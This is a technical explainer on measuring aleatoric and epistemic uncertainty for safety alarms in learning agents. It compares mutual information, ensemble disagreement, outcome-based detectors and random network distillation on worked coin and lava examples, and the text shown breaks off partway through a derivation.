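*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes starting from the decision to be made. Each combination of an action and a true state has a loss, which measures how bad the result is. Uncertainty is the expected loss of the best available action, given one's beliefs. This is the variance when the action is to name a number and the loss is squared error, and the entropy when the action is to state probabilities and the loss is surprise.

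Other losses give quite different measures. Suppose a robot can walk on or stop. Walking into lava has a loss of 100, stopping on safe ground has a loss of 1, and the right choice has no loss. If the chance of lava is p, the expected loss is 100p for walking on and 1 − p for stopping. The better action's expected loss peaks at 0.99, when p is 1/101 and the entropy is only 0.08 bits. At an even chance of lava, the entropy is at its maximum of 1 bit, but the robot should obviously stop, and its expected loss is 0.5.

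To find out how much of the uncertainty is reducible, Bickford Smith and colleagues compare the uncertainty now with the uncertainty expected after unlimited new data:

reducible part = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after unlimited new data

Whether an outcome counts as irreducibly random depends on the loss, the method that turns data into predictions, and the policy for collecting the data. The policy can stop mattering under strict conditions, including a correct model, exact Bayesian updating and data that densely cover all possible inputs. An agent entering unfamiliar states does not meet the last condition.

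On this view, mutual information only estimates the reducible part of the uncertainty, and the paper shows that the estimate can be poor when data are few. For example, the new coin of unknown bias has an epistemic score of 0.28 bits, which is an average over every bias the coin might have. Unlimited tossing would reduce the uncertainty about the next toss by 0.53 bits if the coin lands heads 90% of the time, but not at all if the coin is fair.

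Nobody has unlimited data, so Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating how much a realistic amount of new data would help. They also warn that a model's uncertainty alone doesn't reliably show whether to trust the model, and say people should check that uncertainty against evidence from outside the model.

### A region that the training data never reach

Machine-learning papers still commonly distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty by whether more data can remove it. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), for example, describes aleatoric uncertainty as variability that no amount of further training could remove. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that defining epistemic uncertainty as what more training data removes contradicts the standard measure, mutual information.

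Young's proof uses a world with two regions, 0 and 1, and a hidden bit J that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In region 0, every label is a fair coin flip, independent of J. In region 1, every label equals J. All the training data come from region 0, and the learner must predict a label in region 1.

The training labels in region 0 are coin flips whatever the value of J, so they carry no information about it. However many the learner sees, both values of J remain equally likely, and the total uncertainty about the label in region 1 remains 1 bit. Someone who knew J would know that label, so the aleatoric part is zero and the mutual information between J and the label is the whole bit. A single observation in region 1 reveals J and removes this uncertainty.

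Young calls this the non-partition theorem because the uncertainty is neither epistemic nor aleatoric. An inconsistency theorem follows almost immediately. All the uncertainty is epistemic according to the measure, but more training data does not reduce it, so by definition it must be aleatoric. Since the measured aleatoric part is zero, no classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition.

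The contradiction remains even if labels in region 1 are noisy. If they differ from J 10% of the time, the label has 0.47 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Data from region 0 never reduce the epistemic uncertainty, but ten observations from region 1 reduce it to below 0.01 bits.

The practical problem also arises when region 1 is very rare in the training data instead of absent. Suppose one example in a million comes from region 1, again with 10% of labels differing from J. The epistemic uncertainty shrinks to zero in the long run, but by Young's bound at least a quarter of it remains after 780,000 examples, because by then the learner has most likely seen region 1 at most once.

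More of the usual data can even increase epistemic uncertainty. In another of Young's examples, two hypotheses agree about a curve wherever there are data but disagree about how strongly it varies further out. Increasing the observations from 2 to 32 raised the epistemic uncertainty at a point outside the data by about a quarter, because the extra observations moved the hypotheses' predictions for that point further apart without helping to decide which hypothesis was right.

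An observation can also change uncertainty from aleatoric to epistemic without changing its amount. Suppose J and Y are independent fair bits, and a sensor reports only whether they are equal. Before the reading, knowing J would not help to predict Y, so the 1 bit of uncertainty about Y is aleatoric. After the reading, Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but knowing J would determine it, so the 1 bit of uncertainty is now epistemic.

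Young's remedy is to say which data one has in mind when calling uncertainty reducible. This gives three categories:

| Kind of uncertainty | What removes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Nothing, within the chosen model | The next toss of a familiar fair coin |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | More of the same data | The bias of a coin that the agent keeps tossing |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Only data from elsewhere, or gathered in another way | The hidden bit in region 1 |

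### "Reducible in principle"

Most researchers would probably say that epistemic uncertainty is reducible in principle, by some data or other. Young anticipates this reply and gives two answers. First, the reply abandons the definition as written, because "some data or other" includes data from outside the training distribution, and one then has to say which data are allowed. Second, if any data are allowed, the definition agrees with the measure and the contradiction disappears, but it no longer implies that ordinary training will reduce the uncertainty.

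Young's other answer is that researchers' methods rely on the narrow reading even when the researchers would not defend it. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data of the usual kind. Researchers often validate a new score by showing that it falls as the training set grows, and at least one well-known method builds this fall into its formula.

The argument is convincing as a criticism of those practices, but it is weaker against definitions based on knowledge. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on correcting both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, calls uncertainty aleatoric if someone who knew the true probabilities would still face it. By that test, the uncertainty in region 1 is clearly epistemic. The paper also says that epistemic uncertainty should shrink with more training data, but this fails when all the data come from region 0.

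### Choosing a test for an alarm score

Region 1 corresponds to the lava that a safety alarm is meant to detect. A score that fell there as the agent gathered more experience of region 0 would be dangerous, because the agent would have learned nothing more about the lava. Whether a score shrinks with more of the same data is therefore the wrong test for an alarm. A score equal to one divided by the number of training examples would pass perfectly, even though it ignores the input and is useless as an alarm, while the exact mutual information in region 1 would fail.

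A better test keeps one region out of the training data. As the agent gathers more data elsewhere, the score should fall in the places it visits but stay high in the omitted region until the agent observes that region, and then fall there too. Young points out that a single epistemic number conflates two recommendations, to collect more data and to collect different data. This test also separates them.

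Checking calibration, meaning whether events forecast at 50% happen half the time, does not expose the problem, because a 50% forecast in region 1 is perfectly calibrated over many worlds in which J is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Young also proves that disagreement among separately trained networks, the most common practical estimate of epistemic uncertainty, can vanish in region 1 while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same.

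The mutual information is high in region 1 only because the model includes J, and so allows that region 1 may follow its own rule. Suppose a simpler model assumed that one coin produces the labels everywhere. After a million flips in region 0, it would predict an even chance in region 1 with complete confidence and classify the whole bit of uncertainty as aleatoric, so the alarm would not go off. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the term "model uncertainty" for uncertainty about whether the set of hypotheses is right. They count it as epistemic, but say that it is very difficult to capture and that most methods ignore it.

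### The defence of the two-way distinction

Some critics want to give up the two categories. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* argues that popular definitions directly contradict each other and proposes a spectrum of uncertainties instead. According to Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Sale and colleagues (2026) hold that the distinction is still valid and that the trouble lies in the limits of current mathematical frameworks.

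Young's theorems are compatible with this defence. They prove that one measure conflicts with one definition, and a defender can keep the distinction by giving up the definition. Someone with the missing knowledge would also not have the uncertainty in either of Young's epistemic categories, so one can read the three-way division as a refinement of the old one. But the defence can't justify the assumption that an engineer can tell from one number whether more training will help.

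Alamri and colleagues offer a defence of their own, at least of the measures. They argue that nobody needs to choose a measure of uncertainty by debate, because it follows from the choice of loss. They imagine drawing outcomes from the model's own predictions and scoring the true probabilities against them. The average loss then splits into three parts:

average loss = bias + epistemic part + aleatoric part

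If the loss is surprise, the epistemic part equals the mutual information and the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual predictions. The bias measures how far the model's overall prediction is from the truth. Other losses give other measures from the literature, so researchers working on the same model can get different answers without making a mistake.

The bias matters most for an alarm in an unfamiliar place. Suppose the model assumes one coin everywhere, but labels in region 1 are 1 with a probability of 90%. The aleatoric part is 1 bit, the epistemic part is practically zero and the bias is 0.74 bits. Alamri and colleagues treat the bias as a check against reality rather than as uncertainty, while other researchers they discuss count it as epistemic uncertainty. The agent cannot calculate the bias from the model alone, because it would need the true probabilities in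 region 1.

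## Ensemble disagreement: whether several models predict the same thing

Calculating mutual information exactly requires a probability distribution over all the model's parameters, which is impractical for a network with millions of weights. A common substitute is to train several networks on the same task and measure how much their predictions differ. The networks should agree where the data determine the answer, but elsewhere their predictions depend on chance differences in their training.

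### Training the networks

In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) used disagreement between models to make an agent explore. They took the idea from "query by committee", a 1992 method for choosing which examples a person should label next.

Their agent has five networks, each with different random starting weights. Each network also trains on its own bootstrap sample, drawn at random from the agent's experience with replacement, so it contains some transitions several times and leaves others out. From the current observation and action, each network learns to predict the next observation. The agent's curiosity reward is the variance of the five predictions:

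variance score = average over networks of ‖fₘ − f̄‖²

Here fₘ is the prediction of network m and f̄ is the average of all the predictions. The formula does not contain the actual next observation, so this is an input-only score.

A network that minimizes its squared error on a random outcome learns the average outcome. For a coin, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, this is the share of heads in the network's sample. After a thousand tosses with 500 heads, the share in a bootstrap sample typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.016, so the variance score is about 0.00025. Because the toss is random, every network's prediction is still off by about 0.5 on every toss, but the networks all predict nearly the same value.

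Networks can also agree when an outcome is not random but hard to predict. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm moving a bunch of keys, where the position of each key is very hard to predict. If the networks are all too simple for the task, they may settle on the same average prediction. This prevents endless false alarms about the keys, but it can also hide how poorly the agent understands them.

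### Results with noise

Pathak and colleagues devised the handwritten-digit test that Mavor-Parker and colleagues later used. The disagreement score fell almost to zero for both predictable and random pairs of digits, while prediction error stayed higher for the random pairs. In the maze with a TV and a remote control, the agent rewarded for disagreement did better than one rewarded for prediction error, but the two did about equally well without the TV.

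Disagreement also worked better in Atari games where, at each step, the game was equally likely to carry out the agent's chosen action or repeat the previous one. In Pong, the agent using disagreement started slightly more slowly but eventually scored higher.

When Pathak and colleagues rewarded the agent for variance in the networks' errors instead of variance in their predictions, it explored much less well. Two networks can make errors of the same size but predict quite different things, for example if one prediction is too high and the other is too low. They also got worse results in the noisy games when they replaced the ensemble with dropout, which takes less compute and uses a single network with random units switched off at each prediction.

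In all these experiments the networks kept learning as the agent explored. Once an alarm's networks are frozen, any disagreement that remains about a noisy state is permanent.

### Variance and mutual information

If each network predicts probabilities, the ensemble can also estimate mutual information. Each network then stands for one possible setting of the parameters θ:

mutual-information score = H[average prediction] − average of H[pₘ(y)]

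Here pₘ(y) is the prediction of network m. With M networks, the score cannot exceed log₂ M bits, because an outcome can reveal at most which network is right. The limit is about 2.3 bits for five networks, while the variance score has no such limit.

Many systems use the variance of the predicted means. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, for example, computes it across an ensemble of small networks that each predict one step ahead. This variance still depends on how noisy the state is.

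Suppose outcomes in a state have Gaussian noise with a known variance v, and the agent has visited the state n times with no earlier knowledge of the average outcome. The predicted means of an ideal ensemble then have a variance of v/n. The next outcome has a total variance of v + v/n, of which v is noise. The entropy of a Gaussian is half the base-2 logarithm of its variance, plus a constant, so the mutual information is:

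½ log₂(v + v/n) − ½ log₂ v = ½ log₂(1 + 1/n)

The noise v cancels out, so the score depends only on the number of visits. The table compares two states with the same noise levels as the noisy and quiet rooms in the earlier example.

| State | Noise variance v | Visits n | Variance of the means | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy and familiar | 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.007 bits |
| Quiet and almost new | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 bits |

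A variance threshold high enough to keep the alarm silent in the noisy state after 100 visits also keeps it silent in a quiet state the agent has seen only once. Mutual information differs between the two states by a factor of about 70.

Mutual information doesn't reflect how large the disagreement is in practical terms. A state seen once scores half a bit even if the uncertainty is only a thousandth of a millimetre. The score also depends on the networks' estimates of the noise, which may be wrong in an unfamiliar state. Suppose the predicted means in a new room have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the noise there has a standard deviation of 0.1. With a large ensemble that estimates the noise correctly, the score is about 1.2 bits. If the networks wrongly estimate the noise's standard deviation as 1, as in the noisy room, the score falls to 0.03 bits, while the variance score is 0.04 in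 both cases.

### Disagreement on the four test cases

The table gives scores for an ideal ensemble, whose members differ in proportion to the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data. The familiar coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses.

| Situation | Variance score | Mutual-information score |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar fair coin | 0.00025 | 0.0007 bits |
| New coin of unknown bias | 0.083 | 0.28 bits |
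| New state with one fixed outcome | Depends on how differently the networks extrapolate | Depends on how differently the networks extrapolate |
| Familiar coin swapped for a loaded one | 0.00025 | 0.0007 bits |

Both scores separate the familiar coin from the new one by a factor of more than 300, which neither surprise nor noise-corrected prediction error could do. The score for the new coin falls as the networks learn from more tosses. But real networks may not behave like the ideal ensemble. If they have only seen fair coins, they may all predict an even chance for the new coin too, and then the alarm will not fire.

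In a new state with a fixed outcome, the alarm can fire before the agent opens the door or steps into the lava. Once the networks have learned the outcome, they agree and the alarm stops. This early warning requires the networks' predictions to differ beforehand, and they may not, since the networks usually share the same design and much of the same data.

Ensemble disagreement misses the swapped coin, as would any input-only score from a frozen model. Further training does not help. Suppose the replacement lands heads 900 times in the next thousand tosses and the networks learn from the whole record. The overall share of heads is now 70%, so they all predict about 0.7, although the true chance is 0.9. They also agree more closely than before the swap, with the variance of their predictions down by more than half to about 0.0001.

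### When training removes the disagreement

Young proves two theorems about how real ensembles differ from the ideal one. The first, the collapse theorem, applies to networks trained on many different worlds, such as those that learn to adapt to a new dataset without changing their weights.

Young gives the example of the noisy two-region world, where labels in region 1 match the hidden bit J 90% of the time and data from region 0 contain no information about J. In each simulated world, a network receives data from region 0, predicts a label in region 1, and then trains on the correct answer. Because J varies from world to world, the best single forecast gives each label an even chance. Every well-trained network arrives at this forecast, so the disagreement disappears even though J is still just as uncertain in any one world.

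To represent this uncertainty, half the networks would have to predict a 10% chance that the label is 1, and the other half would have to predict a 90% chance. But each would have a higher average loss than a network that predicted 50%, so training removes the differences that the score is meant to measure.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The networks can represent the best forecast, and there is only one.
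- Training brings a network close to that forecast from almost any random start.
- The disagreement score is bounded, changes continuously with the predictions, and is zero when they are identical.

When there are finitely many possible labels, both the variance and the mutual-information score meet the third condition.

Young tested the theorem with ensembles of eight small networks, measuring information in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The true mutual information was 0.368 nats throughout. Averaged over ten ensembles, the estimate fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats after 3,000 times as much training. The early estimate was no more meaningful than the late one, because it mostly reflected the networks' random starting weights.

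An alarm's ensemble has usually trained on a single agent's experience, with no correct answers from region 1. Its training then does not push the networks towards the same prediction there, so the collapse theorem does not directly apply.

### Disagreement left over from the starting weights

Young's other result, the inflation theorem, is closer to this case. It covers linear models with more weights than training examples, trained until they fit noiseless data exactly. Training changes the weights only in directions that the training inputs cover. With 60 weights and 20 examples, at least 40 directions remain uncovered, and there each model keeps its random starting weights. Young shows that the variance of the predictions for a new input x is:

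ensemble variance = α² ‖x⊥‖²

Here x⊥ is the part of x that lies in the uncovered directions, and α is the scale of the starting weights, which engineers choose to make training work well. If the true weights came from a Gaussian distribution with scale τ, the correct variance would be τ² ‖x⊥‖². The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², so if α is a tenth of τ, the variance is a hundred times too small.

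In an experiment with ensembles of 256 models, the formula matched the measured variance with a median error of 1.9%, across starting scales that differed by a factor of about 300. The ensemble gave the correct variance only where α equaled τ.

This is a serious problem for anyone who reads the score as an amount of uncertainty, but less serious for an alarm. The factor ‖x⊥‖² is zero for an input that the training data fully cover and grows with the uncovered part, so the score still ranks inputs by novelty. Changing α multiplies every score by the same amount, and engineers would compensate for this by setting the threshold on normal runs. But they could not reuse that threshold for an ensemble with different starting weights. The theorem covers only linear models, and in a deep network the starting weights may affect the ranking too.

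### Adding a random prior

One response is to design the random differences between members. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give each member of the ensemble a second network with random weights that never change. The member's prediction is the sum of the two networks' outputs, and training adjusts only the trainable network until the sum fits the data. Far from the data, the members' predictions still differ because their fixed networks differ.

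The fixed networks represent what the designer considers plausible before seeing any data. In Young's linear example, this means setting α equal to τ, which makes the ensemble variance correct. If the data are noisy, each member also needs its own random noise added to its training targets. Young accepts that ensembles set up this way can represent the true uncertainty, and applies the inflation theorem to the usual ensembles, which leave these steps out.

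The designer still has to choose the scale of the fixed networks, and data from familiar states cannot directly show whether it suits unfamiliar ones. Random priors would not prevent the collapse either. A flexible network that trains on answers from region 1 in many worlds can learn to cancel its fixed part, and every member would again predict 50%. (Fixed random networks are also the basis of random network distillation, a cheaper method that in idealized cases gives the same score as ensemble variance.)

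### Detecting changed dynamics

An alarm can also use an ensemble without measuring disagreement. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEDM, a detector for severe changes in an agent's environment. The version that Mittag and colleagues tested is the outcome-based detector described earlier. It measures how far the actual next state lies from the nearest candidate drawn from an ensemble.

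Taking the nearest candidate helps with simple randomness. For a fair coin, some candidates will be close to heads and others close to tails, so the score stays low on every toss. It also stays low after a loaded coin replaces the fair one, because the loaded coin still lands only on heads or tails.

A screen of static is harder because no candidate will match thousands of random pixels. For the 84-by-84 frame in the earlier example, even the nearest of a hundred candidates would typically have a squared error above 1,100, almost twice the 588 of a model that always predicts plain grey.

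Disagreement can even make this alarm less sensitive. When the networks disagree in a new state, their candidates are spread widely, so one candidate is more likely to be close to the actual outcome.

Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with a robot arm. The tests altered gravity or the agent's body mass (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, *DEEDEE*, 2025). PEDM detected the changes better than earlier methods. The DEEDEE detector, which uses only the average of recent observations and their similarity to the latest one, matched or beat more complicated detectors in later tests.

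Mittag and colleagues compared PEDM with pure disagreement by the area under the curve, here on a scale where 1 is perfect. On a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of fault, PEDM averaged 0.874 and disagreement 0.720. In their later comparison on six tasks, Mittag and colleagues found a smaller gap:

| Detector | Uses the outcome? | Average area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Yes | 0.917 |
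| Prediction error of a single network | Yes | 0.911 |
| Ensemble disagreement | No | 0.864 |

The single network did almost as well as PEDM, so most of PEDM's advantage over disagreement probably comes from using the outcome. Disagreement was helped by the fact that three of the four kinds of fault altered the agent's observations, which made the inputs themselves look unusual.

The lunar lander test most like the swapped coin changed only the effect of the main engine, and only while it was firing. PEDM had the highest score of the eight detectors, but it was just 0.636.

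### False alarms and real danger

Haider, Roscher and colleagues later tested whether such alarms prevent accidents, in *Can you trust your Agent?* (2024). They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 attempts under normal conditions. They then changed the task in five ways, for example by making the box twenty times heavier or replacing it with a sphere. They counted it as an accident if the object fell to the floor, or fell onto the table from more than ten centimetres.

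In the first evaluation, every step in a changed task counted as abnormal. With its threshold low enough to catch 95% of these steps, PEDM also fired on 36% of normal steps on average. This false-alarm rate was 4% for an oversized box but 87% for the heavy one. A detector that only measured the distance to the nearest state in the training data did about as well overall.

They then set the threshold so that 99% of normal steps would pass, and counted an alarm as correct only if it came early enough for stopping the arm to prevent an accident. PEDM gave early enough warning of 65% of the preventable accidents, but it also fired in 81% of the cases with no preventable accident. Many of those alarms were correct about novelty, since the task had changed, but an operator would still experience them as false alarms. The study covered only deterministic environments, so these figures don't show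 how PEDM handles familiar randomness.

### Disagreement between robot policies

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) measures disagreement about what to do instead of what will happen. A large network turns camera images and a written instruction into a short series of robot movements. It starts with random numbers and changes them in small steps until they describe the movements. At each step, it calculates a velocity, which is the direction and speed of the change.

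Velocity-field disagreement compares the velocities that two copies of the policy calculate from the same intermediate point. If s runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished action, the divergence between the two copies' action distributions is:

divergence = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) · E‖u₁ − u₂‖² ds

Here u₁ and u₂ are the two velocities, and E is an average over the points the first copy passes through. Römer and colleagues approximate the integral with a few steps. They show that the average divergence between pairs of copies is an approximate upper bound on the mutual information, so this score belongs with the mutual-information form.

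The method separates ignorance from a choice between several learned actions. If human demonstrators sometimes passed an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, two well-trained copies will have learned both routes. Their finished actions may differ by chance, but their velocities at the same point should agree. Across three robot policies, the rank correlation between greater velocity disagreement and a lower success rate was 0.44 to 0.71. For disagreement between independently generated actions, it was only −0.12 to 0.50.

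Training such policies from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Römer and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained policy twice, with the data in a different order each time. Both copies therefore started from the same weights. In Young's linear example, models with identical starting weights would agree exactly, even far from the data. The robot policies' disagreement was useful nonetheless, but the two copies could share mistakes from their common pretraining.

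Römer and colleagues tested the score as a failure alarm in two simulated settings and on a real robot arm. In one test, the arm had to stack bowls with unfamiliar objects, such as fruit, in the background. They set the thresholds using only successful runs, 10 or 20 per task. Two of the four rival detectors looked for unusual observations, one using random network distillation and the other estimating how probable the observation was. The remaining two measured how consistent or how varied the policy's actions were.

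Velocity disagreement reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failed runs and on successful ones) of 72%. This was 8 percentage points higher than the best rival, which estimated how probable the observations were. The gain came from fewer false alarms, which velocity disagreement raised on 19% of successful runs, compared with 42% for that rival and 46% for random network distillation. If these averages cover the same runs, velocity disagreement caught about 63% of failures and the best rival about 70%.

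The comparison counted an alarm as false whenever the robot succeeded, even in a scene it had never encountered. This rule suits an operator who wants to know when the robot will fail. It is less suitable for an alarm meant to mark states where nobody has checked the reward, because a robot can confidently complete a task it should not be doing.

On the real robot, two copies gave a balanced accuracy of 73% and made each decision take about 1.5 times as long. Four copies raised accuracy to 78%, but each decision took about 2.5 times as long.

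## Random network distillation: whether an input resembles the training data

An ensemble needs several trained networks, which adds computation to training and to every decision. Random network distillation trains only one network, to copy the outputs of another whose weights are random and never change. The copy is accurate on inputs like those in the training data and usually poor elsewhere, so the copying error can serve as a novelty score.

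### The two networks

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced the method as a bonus for exploring agents. The fixed network, called the target, turns an observation x into a list of numbers, f(x). The numbers have no meaning, but the same observation always produces the same list. The trained network, called the predictor, receives the same observation and outputs a list of its own, f̂(x). Training makes the two lists as similar as possible on the observations the agent has collected:

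loss = average over training inputs of ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The alarm score for a new input x is the same squared difference, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖², which depends only on the input. Engineers can judge an action before the agent takes it by feeding the action into both networks along with the observation, as *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* does.

Burda and colleagues first tried the method on images of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on zeros mixed with varying numbers of examples of another digit, then measured the score on new images of that digit. The score was lower when the training set contained more examples of the digit.

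In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the novelty score jumped when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up an object. Once the agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. An alarm should give high scores to hazards the agent has seldom met, although this is awkward when the score is used to guide exploration.

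The target network cannot adapt to the scale of its inputs, so Burda and colleagues subtracted a running average from each input and divided the result by a running standard deviation. An alarm should freeze both values after training. If it kept updating them, a lasting sensor fault would gradually look normal.

### Which noise disappears

Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong:

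- The predictor has seen few similar examples.
- The correct answer is random.
- The predictor lacks necessary information or is too simple.
- Training has failed to find the best predictor available.

Prediction error indicates novelty only when it comes from a lack of similar training data. Random network distillation removes error caused by randomness in the target, because the target's output is a deterministic function of the input. It also removes error caused by a predictor that cannot represent the target, provided the two networks have the same design, since some setting of the predictor's weights then copies the target exactly.

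For the familiar coin, suppose the target outputs 0.3 for a picture of heads and −0.8 for a picture of tails. A world model has to predict the picture before the toss, and its squared error never falls below 0.25. The distillation predictor receives the picture after the toss and only has to output the matching number. It has learned both numbers, so the score is close to zero on every toss.

In OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, a post announcing the method, Burda and Edwards called it "immune to the noisy-TV problem". In the paper, Burda and colleagues claim only that distillation avoids the second and third sources of error, and they acknowledge that in practice prediction error comes from a mixture of all four. They also note that a powerful enough training method might find a predictor that copies the target on every possible input, which would leave no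 novelty signal, but they report that ordinary training did not do this in the digit experiment.

As in Pathak and colleagues' tests, their Atari games randomly repeated some of the agent's actions. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because it could not predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary. Its average final score was 400, compared with 8,152 for the agent using distillation. This is good evidence that distillation copes with randomness like the coin's, where each possible outcome is a familiar picture.

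Static is different because every frame is new. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, an 84×84-pixel frame could take 2⁷⁰⁵⁶ forms, so the agent will never see the same one twice. The score can fall only if the predictor learns to match the target's output on static in general.

The predictor could learn to match the target on new frames of static if the target were simple. If each output were a weighted sum of the pixels, the predictor could learn all 7,056 weights from about as many frames of static. It would then match the target on every possible image, so the score would be zero on a picture of lava as well as on new static. With a more complicated target, both lava and new static can keep high scores.

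Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, give a formula for this trade-off. Their target consists of random waves instead of a neural network. A setting α, the bandwidth, controls how far apart two inputs must be before the target's outputs for them become unrelated. If an observation contains q noisy components, each with standard deviation σ, the average correlation between the target's outputs for two views of the same state is:

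(1 + 2σ²/α²)^(−q/2)

With a thousand noisy components, σ = 0.1 and α = 1, the target's outputs for two views of the same state have a correlation of about 0.00005, so they are practically unrelated. Raising α to 10 increases the correlation to 0.90. But it also increases the correlation for two different states a distance of 1 apart, with no noise, from 0.61 to 0.995, so a predictor that has learned to match the target on one of them will almost inevitably match it on the other.

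Jeong and colleagues accept that their method does not by itself solve the noisy TV problem. They suggest using a large bandwidth for the noisy components and a small one for the rest, which requires the designer to know which components are noise.

### Distillation on the four test cases

The score depends on how an input looks and not on what follows from it.

| Situation | Distillation score |
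|---|---|
| Familiar fair coin | Near zero |
| New coin of unknown bias | High if the coin looks new, until its appearance becomes familiar |
| New state with one fixed outcome | High on first contact if the state looks new |
| Familiar coin swapped for a loaded one | Near zero if the two coins look alike |

Distillation handles the new state better than the scores in earlier sections. Its score doesn't change if a world model happens to predict the outcome correctly or the members of an ensemble agree on it. If the lava looks unlike anything in the training data, the alarm can fire before the robot steps into it.

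Random network distillation responds correctly to the new coin partly by coincidence. If an agent had watched the coin lying on a table for a week, sometimes heads up and sometimes tails up, it would get a score near zero on the first toss, even though it knew nothing about the coin's bias. A new coin that looked exactly like the old one would not set off the alarm.

The swapped coin produces the same two pictures as before, but in different proportions, so the alarm does not fire. Polishing the original coin or changing the lighting might set it off, even though the odds would be unchanged.

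Engineers could give the networks the state, the action and the next state together, which would make the score outcome-based. The alarm could then detect a door that now opened onto a different familiar room, because the combination would be new. It would still miss the swapped coin, because a toss followed by heads and a toss followed by tails are both familiar combinations. Feeding in the last twenty tosses would not help much either, because there are about a million possible sequences of that length, and most sequences from a fair coin would be new inputs, like frames of static.

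### Why the score can equal ensemble variance

Young's linear example, in which training leaves some directions of the weights uncovered, shows how distillation is related to ensembles. If the target and the predictor are both linear models of this kind, then once the predictor copies the target on all the training inputs, their weights differ only in the uncovered directions, where both still have their random starting values. On a new input x, the error is therefore the difference between two independent random numbers, each with variance α²‖x⊥‖², where α is again the scale of the starting weights and x⊥ the uncovered part of x. This gives:

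expected squared error = 2α² ‖x⊥‖²

The distillation score is on average exactly twice the ensemble variance of α²‖x⊥‖², and it depends on the starting scale in the same way.

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves the same relation for infinitely wide neural networks. The wider a network is, the less each weight has to change to fit the data. At infinite width, the network behaves like a linear model built on a fixed set of features. For any input, half the expected squared distillation error then equals the variance of an ensemble's predictions.

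A second result is that if the target and predictor each have K outputs, half their average squared error follows the same probability distribution as the variance of an ensemble of K + 1 networks. The score's random variation is typically √(2/K) of its average, which is 71% for an ensemble of five networks and 6% for a target and predictor with 512 outputs each. This explains much of the method's appeal, because adding outputs takes far less computation than adding networks.

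### A version that matches Bayesian inference

Ensemble variance is not generally the correct uncertainty, even for infinitely wide networks. It matches the variance of a Bayesian posterior, which is the uncertainty that remains after updating correctly on the data, only if two functions called kernels agree, and in an ordinary deep network they do not. The first kernel describes how the networks' random starting outputs vary together across inputs. The second, the neural tangent kernel, describes how training on one input changes the output for another.

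Zanger and colleagues correct this by changing the target to supply exactly the missing variation. For each input, the new target is a first-order estimate of how much the predictor's starting output would change if every weight below the last layer moved by a random amount. After training, the error on a new input is a random draw from the Bayesian posterior, centred on zero. Adding this error to a separately trained prediction of the average gives one plausible value for the quantity being predicted.

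The posterior is correct relative to the prior that describes infinitely wide networks of that design. The theorem gives no guarantee if the designer's expectations about unfamiliar states differ from that prior.

The proofs assume that the ensemble, the predictor and, in the ordinary version, the target have the same design. They also assume that the networks train to completion on a fixed set of data, using all of it at every step, and that the steps are infinitely small. An exploring agent keeps collecting data, so its data set isn't fixed. In a small numerical test with two-layer networks and ten training examples, the gap between the distillation score and ensemble variance shrank sharply as the networks became wider.

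The most important difference is that real networks learn features. An ensemble trained to predict a robot's movement may learn to ignore the colour of the walls, and its members may then make similar predictions in a room with unfamiliar wallpaper. A distillation predictor copies a random function, which, as Jeong and colleagues point out, contains no information about the task from which to learn features. Nothing in its training would teach it to ignore the wallpaper. Zanger and colleagues leave open how far their results hold for networks of practical size.

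Even in the ideal case, the score depends only on the training inputs and not on what happened after them. The members of the matching ensemble train on identical, noiseless data and differ only in their starting weights. The members of Pathak and colleagues' ensemble also trained on different samples, which adds disagreement where data are scarce and noisy. Distillation has no counterpart to this, so under the infinite-width theory it has no way to detect the swapped coin or to measure how well the agent has learned the odds.

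### When unfamiliar inputs score low

Jeong and colleagues found that the perfect copying Burda and colleagues had worried about can happen in part of the input space. They trained a standard predictor on points arranged in a circle. The score was high in some places outside the circle, but in the middle, where there were also no data, it was about as low as on the circle, so an alarm would treat the middle as familiar.

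A case with one training example shows the reason. Let k be the correlation between the target's outputs at the training example and at a new input, and let a be the share of the learned output that the predictor carries over to the new input. If the target's outputs have a variance of 1 and the predictor starts from zero, the average score at the new input is:

1 − 2ak + a²

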